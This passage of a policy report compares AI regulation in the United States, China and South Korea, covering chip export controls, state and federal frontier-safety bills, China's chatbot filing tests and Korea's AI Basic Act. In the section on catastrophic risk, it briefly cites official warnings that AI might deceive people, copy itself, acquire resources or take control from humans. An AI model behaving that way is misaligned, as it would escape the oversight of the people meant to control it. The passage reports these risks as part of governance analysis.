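Export controls are the main binding part of federal AI policy, though they govern who may obtain advanced chips, not how anyone builds or uses a model. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, such as Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, and sales to companies headquartered in China that take delivery elsewhere. Related rules restrict high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make advanced chips.

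The Bureau rates chips by "total processing performance", the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs a licence, and until January 2026 officials would normally have refused one for China.

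A rule issued that month relaxed this policy. Officials may now consider sales to China case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory is not too fast. The H200 qualifies, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. The seller must have an American laboratory test the chips and show that the exports will not cause shortages in the United States. It may ship China no more than half the volume it sells to American customers. The government charges a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. It therefore earns money from sales it had blocked on security grounds, which gives it a reason to approve them.

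Export controls on AI chips suit a government that wants to slow a rival, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, few companies make them, and customs officers can seize them. China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, although Chinese demand, investment and domestic manufacturing also affect the gap. Smuggling weakens the controls considerably. So does renting, because a Chinese company can use restricted chips in data centres abroad over the internet, and the rules generally do not count this as an export.

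Chip export controls also can't recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone can then copy them. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have controlled the weights of some unpublished models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. And export controls don't restrict a careless developer in San Francisco, who can buy as many chips as they can afford.

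### State laws on frontier developers

California filled part of this gap with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, secure model weights and decide whether to release a model. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

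SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set a maximum acceptable level for this risk. Each developer chooses its own limits and must then follow its published framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A cautious framework therefore exposes a company to more liability than a loose one. But the approach also lets outsiders compare companies' promises and lets the attorney general enforce them.

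New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The legislature passed a stricter version in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. California has no such specialised supervisor. Illinois lawmakers passed a third frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. Federal drafts followed shortly afterwards, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with the state laws.

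Colorado regulates uses of AI instead of frontier models. Its 2024 law was the American law most similar to the EU's high-risk rules. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in fields such as employment, housing and credit. Deployers would also have had to carry out impact assessments. After heavy lobbying, the state delayed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one before it had applied. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Under it, a company that uses an automated tool to help decide who gets a job must notify applicants, explain a rejection, and give them a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

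| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, model reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds | Published safety framework, disclosures to a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
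| Colorado's 2026 law | Makers and users of automated tools for important decisions about people | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | $20,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |

Even New York's higher figure, $3 million, is small for a frontier developer. It is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to most of the act. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The state laws rely more on publicity and the risk of a court case than on the size of the fine.

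### Should federal law override the states?

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Congress can preempt state laws, but a president acting alone generally cannot. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) describes in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed.

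On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defends the order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order did not repeal any state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

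Supporters of one national rule have a good argument about frontier models in particular. A developer releases the same model in all fifty states, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. If California required one kind of test and New York another, a company's safety staff would spend time on paperwork that improved neither test. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that can judge whether a model would help someone build a bomb, and no state has anything comparable. Some developers accept that such a rule should be binding. OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main state frontier laws into federal law and then preempt the states, a plan it called "reverse federalism." The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines this plan.

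The first argument for state action is that Congress has passed no general AI law. If it had adopted the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, no frontier developer would have had a binding duty to publish a safety framework in 2026. States can also try out rules on a small scale and correct them, as Colorado did. California's attorney general can act when the federal administration prefers not to, which matters a good deal because federal AI policy has reversed in a single day.

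The existing state laws on frontier AI are not yet much of a patchwork. California and New York use nearly the same thresholds, and their main duties apply to a few companies with large legal departments. The patchwork complaint is stronger for the many state laws on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes, which affect thousands of smaller firms, but those laws address harms that federal frontier bills mostly do not cover. Preemption is therefore easiest to defend when Congress replaces state rules with a federal rule on the same subject that is at least as strong, and hardest to defend when it removes state rules without replacing them.

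### The Trahan–Obernolte bill

Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, have tried to write such an exchange into law. Their first attempt, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act released in June 2026, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed it. Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because its preemption was so sweeping.

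On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 but imposes duties that go well beyond the state law's. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Public report on each new model |
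| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Public safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which could avoid most of SB 53's requirements. A laboratory that sold almost nothing and used its models only internally would still avoid the upper tiers.

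An auditor in the middle tier checks only whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed verifier in the top tier has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. To obtain a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would then have access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. If a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protection, the verifier loses its licence unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives the verifier a reason to look for faults even when its client would prefer a clean report.

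"Good enough" means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes, but few people would accept those odds from a nuclear power station. The bill sets no upper limit on the risk. The public would bear the damage, while the developer would collect much of the benefit.

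The compute threshold is also flawed because the Under Secretary may raise it but not lower it. If better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the department cannot bring that model under the law. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below its own threshold. The bill does count the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which makes the threshold harder to avoid by splitting the training into stages.

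The FRONTIER Act would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and verification duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). State attorneys general could enforce these duties alongside the federal government. The bill also provides for incident reports and for emergency orders against dangerous models, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order.

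In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the statutes they mean. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how businesses use AI, so Colorado's law on hiring decisions would probably survive. The July preemption clause is therefore much narrower than the June one, but the summary gives no expiry date for it. Setting one would make Congress revisit a law about a technology that may look very different in three years.

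The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that it gives developers one clear standard and spares small firms (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far because verifiers can update their methods without waiting for Congress to amend a statute. That flexibility depends heavily on the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. An Under Secretary who disliked regulation could license undemanding verifiers, and the states would by then have lost the power to require better ones. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their first frameworks, so if the bill were signed in early 2027, the frameworks would be due in early 2028.

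### Rival bills and the 2026 elections

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing instead of private verifiers. Under their bill, the Energy Department would run adversarial tests on advanced models, and nobody could release a covered model, even as open source, without taking part. The penalty is at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, $1 million a day is the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency and verification duties. A draft from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office would create a mandatory evaluation programme, establish liability for harm that AI products cause, and ban AI companions for minors.

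Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill but had not released its text by mid-September. A separate House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, concerns emergency shutdowns.

None of these bills had enough support to pass before the elections. Roll Call reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to "self-regulate", while Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

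In November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. They will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills come to a vote, and be able to summon AI executives to testify. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to differing state laws. The FRONTIER Act may do well in the new House, since the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has cited Trahan's work as an example of the party's work on AI. Its preemption clause may do less well, because some Democrats already disliked it and will now have more power to change it.

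Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the old Congress, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Trump can veto bills the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. He might sign a bill that preempted state AI laws, which he has wanted for over a year, so the two sides have something to trade. The New York and Colorado laws will already be in force by the time they begin negotiating.

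## How does China control AI services and models?

In China, a company generally has to complete a government procedure called filing before it can offer a chatbot to the public. Neither the EU nor the United States has such a requirement for ordinary chatbots. Filing is based on regulations that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has issued with other ministries since 2022. These regulations grew out of China's controls on online content. They are strict about a chatbot's answers on politics but much vaguer about the risk that a model could help someone attack a power grid.

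### The main rules and how they fit together

| Instrument | In force | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-algorithm provisions | March 2022 | Feeds, search rankings, personalised suggestions | Binding |
| Deep-synthesis provisions (issued 2022) | January 2023 | Software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video | Binding |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public in mainland China | Binding |
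| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Marking of AI-generated content | Binding, with a mandatory technical standard |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | January 2026 | State support for AI and supervision of its risks; higher fines | Binding, but the AI article sets goals for the state |
| Opinions on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Systems that carry out tasks for a user | Soft law |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | AI companions and similar services | Binding |

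A product can fall under several of these rules at once. For example, a companion app that speaks in a synthetic voice must follow the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI, labelling and human-like services.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms set the pattern for later rules. They require companies to carry out a security assessment and to file any recommendation algorithm that has "public-opinion attributes or social-mobilisation capability", according to a law firm's survey, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The phrase comes from 2018 regulations, which apply it to services that let people express opinions, such as forums, or that could move the public to act. The deep-synthesis provisions extended the filing duty to generated content, and to companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer the service.

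The CAC and six other agencies issued the generative AI measures in July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the political system. They must also use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and take steps against discrimination. The first draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. This change was an early sign that the regulator would relax rules that threatened the industry.

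The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported that a draft amendment would add provisions on AI, and the legislature adopted the amendment in October 2025. Its AI article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening safety supervision, but places no specific duties on developers. The amendment also raises fines, which matter more to companies. An operator that fails to stop prohibited content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases.

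China also regulates newer AI products. Its interim measures on human-like services cover those that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to sustain an emotional relationship with the user, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the measures exclude customer service bots. Companion services need safety assessments, safeguards against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly people. The measures also ban digital clones of real people without their consent, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026).

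The document on agents is much less strict, and does not itself penalize companies that ignore it. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents it as part of "AI plus", the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. The CAC's explanation, translated in Sinocism's *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026), gives phone assistants and cloud-based agents as examples. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the document as highly significant because officials had previously treated agents as just another application of language models.

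Ten government departments also issued trial measures on AI ethics review in April 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes them as turning ethical principles into procedural requirements that officials can check. The measures can apply to research, which the filing procedure does not cover. China's general rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, already require outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health.

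### How a company gets a chatbot approved

AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that companies must file models they have developed, fine-tuned or deployed themselves. An app that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only registration with the local cyberspace office. A Hangzhou company that fine-tunes an open model on travel guides and wants to release it as a chatbot in a phone app would therefore have to file the model first.

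The company then carries out a security assessment. The main guide is *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, most of them concerning political content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of other people's rights. It also sets numerical tests for the training data and the model's answers.

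The company must sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. After collection, human reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and software must check at least a tenth of the whole collection. At least 98% of the items must pass each check. The company must also have a lawful basis for using any personal information in the data.

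Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them regularly. It tests the chatbot on a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. There are two further sets of at least 500 questions each:

- questions the chatbot should refuse, such as requests for content that incites separatism. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300.
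- questions it should answer, including ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300.

Because of the second set, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The chatbot must be able to discuss the political system acceptably.

The company sends the provincial cyberspace office its assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials try the chatbot before the application goes to the national CAC, which publishes the completed filings. The company must separately file the algorithm with the national CAC, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing". For a public chatbot, filing works much like a licence because the company waits for a filing number before it launches, although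 in Chinese law filing usually means notifying the government rather than asking its permission.

The Hangzhou company must also label what its chatbot generates. The CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued the labelling measures, which Morrison Foerster summarises. The measures require a visible label, such as a note beside the text, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when a post is AI-generated. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duty to label it and keep a record for at least six months. These duties began eleven months before the EU's rules on synthetic content.

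Finally, the app must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on its product page. After launch, if the company finds illegal output, it must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

### What has been filed, and what is exempt

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 1,245 generative AI filings by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table shows the growth since 2024, using earlier figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and AppInChina.

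| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are counts of services, including foreign ones, and a company can have several. In November 2026, Apple extended the filing for its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on phones and one human-like service. That is about 15 filings a week, each involving thousands of test questions. Even with provincial offices sharing the work, officials must rely heavily on what companies report about their own models.

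The generative AI measures exempt companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and let its own staff use it without filing anything. A service sold only to customers abroad is also exempt.

The exemption also covers much ordinary business use. If a Chinese employer used an in-house language model to rank job applicants, it would not need to file the model. The applicants would instead depend on the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which requires automated decisions to be fair and transparent. A person seriously affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation and refuse to accept the decision if software alone made it. The law is less detailed than the EU's rules for hiring tools, but it already applies.

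The filing duty applies to services, and publishing an open model's weights for download is not clearly a service of the kind the measures describe. A Chinese developer that publishes weights and also runs a public chatbot has to file the chatbot, but the CAC has no practical control over what people outside China do with the weights.

### Who makes and applies the rules

The CAC leads because the government treats generative AI largely as a matter of online information. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, so the same organisation carries out the party's internet policy and issues the state's regulations. Besides handling filings, it runs enforcement campaigns against AI misuse and receives cybersecurity incident reports under measures that Bird & Bird (2025) describes.

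Other bodies take part when a rule affects their field. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, wants AI to raise growth. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the companies that build it, and the Ministry of Public Security investigates crimes committed with it. All three signed the measures on human-like services, together with the CAC and the State Administration for Market Regulation. In June 2026, financial regulators issued their own guidance on AI in banks and insurers, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊（2026.06.01-2026.06.30）* (2026).

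Joint rules make it less likely that one ministry will undo another's work, and they give agencies that favour growth a say in how strict the rules are. This probably helps explain why the regulator softened the generative AI measures in 2023 and why the document on agents promotes them as much as it regulates them.

Standards bodies set the detailed requirements. TC260 wrote the tests for chatbots, and a mandatory national standard specifies how to attach labels. The market regulator also promotes Chinese standards abroad. In November 2026, it told reporters that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total is better evidence of China's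 industrial reach than of its control of dangerous models.

The detailed requirements are in standards, so the government can change the tests a chatbot must pass without amending any regulation. TC260 had its tests ready about six months after the generative AI measures took effect. The EU also relies on standards, but those for its high-risk rules have taken years.

### Why is there no general AI law?

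The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Geopolitechs reports that it dropped the item in 2025. According to Chambers, a legal guide, lawmakers have moved away from a single comprehensive law towards promoting the industry's healthy development.

The government returned to the idea of a comprehensive AI law in 2026. The State Council's agenda for the year called for faster work on the legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In July, an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The NDRC discussed the law again at a press conference on 3 November. China still had no national AI law at that point, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

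One reason for the delay is that ministries can already do much of what they want without the legislature. The CAC published its draft rules on human-like services on 27 December 2025, and the final version took effect less than seven months later, on 15 July 2026. A general law would take longer to pass and to correct. The government also fears slowing an industry it is counting on. The NDRC's spokesman told the same July briefing that China's AI-related industries were growing by more than 30%.

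Cities and provinces have started writing their own AI laws. Xiamen and Hangzhou both published drafts for comment in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊（2026.07.01-2026.07.31）* (2026). *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Liaowang, presents such local laws as trials for future national rules on AI safety. But the two cities' drafts mainly promote the AI industry, so Beijing may not learn much from them about controlling it.

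China has no general AI law, and its ministries can create only limited penalties on their own authority. The State Council generally caps fines in new ministry rules at 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. The generative AI measures therefore rely on the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information for heavier penalties. A developer whose model is dangerous for another reason, such as an ability to design pathogens, may not have broken any of those laws. A general AI law could create duties and penalties for that case, and could extend them to models that a company uses only internally.

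### Do the rules cover catastrophic risks?

China's leaders talk about these risks openly. President Xi Jinping said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control", and Premier Li Qiang has warned that slow regulation could mean "losing control" of AI, according to eNCA. Their remarks do not amount to support for slowing down. Analysts at the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted by eNCA, wrote in September that a general pause remained outside mainstream Chinese policy. Some in China find it hard to accept calls to slow down from a country whose export controls have restricted Chinese developers for years.

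The most detailed official statement is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024. The first version warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, published a year later, expanded on the danger that extremists could obtain knowledge of such weapons from a model. It also covers cyberattacks, proposes five levels of risk, and recommends that operators be able to stop a system in an extreme situation. The framework is not legally binding, and a developer can complete a filing without following any of its advice.

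The link between the framework and the filing procedure is weak. In its 2024 requirements for chatbots, TC260 tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or replicate themselves, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no tests for these risks. Its tests measure how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer, which is a reasonable way to control political content but poorly suited to controlling weapons.

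A chatbot could pass China's refusal test and still help with biological misuse. Chinese rules forbid content that promotes terrorism, so a company might well include questions about toxins among those its chatbot should refuse, but the chatbot can pass with a refusal rate of 95%. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. One answer may be enough for a terrorist, whereas a few forbidden political remarks are unlikely to bring down a government. A useful test would also measure how much the model's answers help a person with some training, which counting refusals does not do.

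The filing procedure is less suited to assessing the risk of cyberattacks. The greater danger now comes from agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in a network over many steps, and testing for that requires a simulated network and a model with access to tools. Asking a chatbot to write a virus and seeing whether it refuses is not enough. The procedure is even less suited to assessing loss of control, which concerns how a system behaves when it pursues a goal unsupervised, including inside the laboratory that built it. Chinese research institutes study some of these dangers, but a filing does not depend on their results.

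Some Chinese experts want stricter controls than China now requires. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation that China hosts. Contributors came from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The report treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns at present, because they already cause real harm. It also says that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood and need study in advance. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before release, limits set in advance and a way to shut the system down. These measures are close to what the EU's Code of Practice asks of its signatories and go well beyond what China requires for filing.

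The opposing view is that China is ahead because it has rules at all. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, argues that China's extensive framework undermines the assumption that global governance must start with rules from the United States and its allies. Much evidence supports this. US federal policy on frontier models is voluntary, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027. China has had binding rules for public chatbots since August 2023 and has checked more than a thousand services before release.

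China is ahead on binding rules for public AI services, but not on rules for frontier risk. Unlike California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, China's filing rules contain no training-compute threshold and no extra duties for the most capable models. A laboratory does not have to file a model that only its own researchers use, even if that model is far more powerful than a public travel chatbot, which must pass thousands of test questions.

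This gap would be easier to close in China than in the United States, at least for public services. TC260 could add tests for biological and cyber capabilities to its standard, and the CAC could refuse a filing number to any model that failed them. Congress would have to pass a law to give an American agency the same power. But a stricter standard would still not cover models used only internally, and it would do little about open weights already released.

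### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders. Others, such as Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), and by November there were 38 founding members. On 6 November, China became the first to ratify the agreement, through the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and a broad mandate to promote cooperation and safe development. A foreign ministry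 spokesman said it would concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries and on building their AI capacity (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

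## Why do South Korea's and Japan's AI laws differ so much?

South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024 and Japan passed its own in May 2025, and both governments mainly wanted to help their AI industries grow. Yet South Korea's AI Basic Act gives companies duties and lets officials fine those that ignore them, while Japan's AI Promotion Act gives nearly all its duties to the government itself. In practice, the two countries' rules differ less than these laws do, because South Korea's fines are small and mostly suspended, and Japan controls many AI products through older laws.

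### High-impact and high-performance AI in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT applies it. Most of the Act promotes the industry, for example by supporting data centres and start-ups. Only six of the 46 articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) set out companies' main duties. These duties concern high-impact, high-performance and generative AI (Jie, 2026).

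South Korea's law classes an AI system as high-impact if it is used in a listed field and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists the fields: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and lending, transport, public bodies' decisions about citizens, and school assessment. The government can add more by decree. Software that reminds patients of appointments is used in health care but is unlikely to harm anyone, so it would probably fall outside the category.

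Before offering a product, a company must judge whether it is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to decide. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, the provider of a high-impact system must:

- run a risk management plan
- prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results
- take measures to protect users
- have people manage and supervise the system
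- keep documents that prove all this for five years

A company must also publish the main points of its plans and the names of the people who supervise the system. The Act encourages but doesn't require companies to assess a system's effects on basic rights. Public bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

A system counts as high-performance AI only if its training used at least 10^26 operations, it applies state-of-the-art technology, and it is likely to affect basic rights widely and significantly. The provider must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system and send the results to the minister.

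The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can belong to both categories and be subject to both sets of duties. A bank's loan-screening service built on a very large model might belong to both, while a tumour detector trained on a few dozen chips would be high-impact AI only.

Korean officials called the duties for high-performance AI a world first. South Korea may well be the first single country to put such duties into national law, but similar ones already applied in the EU and California.

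### Does any model meet the threshold?

Some American models almost certainly meet the computing-power threshold of 10^26 operations. At an average of 40% of their theoretical peak, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips need between nine and ten months to perform that many operations, and the largest American companies have many times that number of chips. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Some later models are probably larger.

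It is less certain whether the Korean duties apply to these models, because the other two conditions call for judgement. A leading developer could not easily deny using state-of-the-art technology, but it could argue that its model affects nobody's rights until another company builds a hiring or lending service on it. The ministry could reply that a model with hundreds of millions of users affects rights widely, regardless of what other companies build on it.

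Korean developers are probably well below the threshold, since the country has so few AI chips, so for now the duty falls on foreign companies. The ministry would reach them through the local representatives that the Act requires large foreign providers to appoint. An efficient developer such as DeepSeek could stay below the threshold and have no duties under this part of the Act, because the ministry, unlike the European Commission, cannot designate smaller models.

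### Labels, fines and the grace period

Companies must tell users in advance when a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must label what generative AI produces. A watermark that only software can read is enough for most output, but a deepfake needs a label that people will clearly notice. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, explains that a chatbot or game can make the disclosure in its interface. Synthetic content that users can download or share needs clearer labelling. A company need not give notice if the use of AI is obvious or solely for internal business.

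The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Officials can fine a company directly for failing to give advance notice. If a company fails to label its output or neglects its duties for high-impact AI, officials must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. For a company with yearly revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue, a thousandth of the EU's ceiling for breaking its high-risk rules. The maximum fine is also below the European Commission's lowest estimate of the cost of making one high-risk system comply with EU law. A Korean company concerned only with money might risk the fine.

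Even these fines are mostly on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Suspending investigations probably matters more than suspending fines, because the ministry will have little independent evidence of who is complying when the grace period ends. Other regulators, including the privacy commission, keep their own powers during the grace period.

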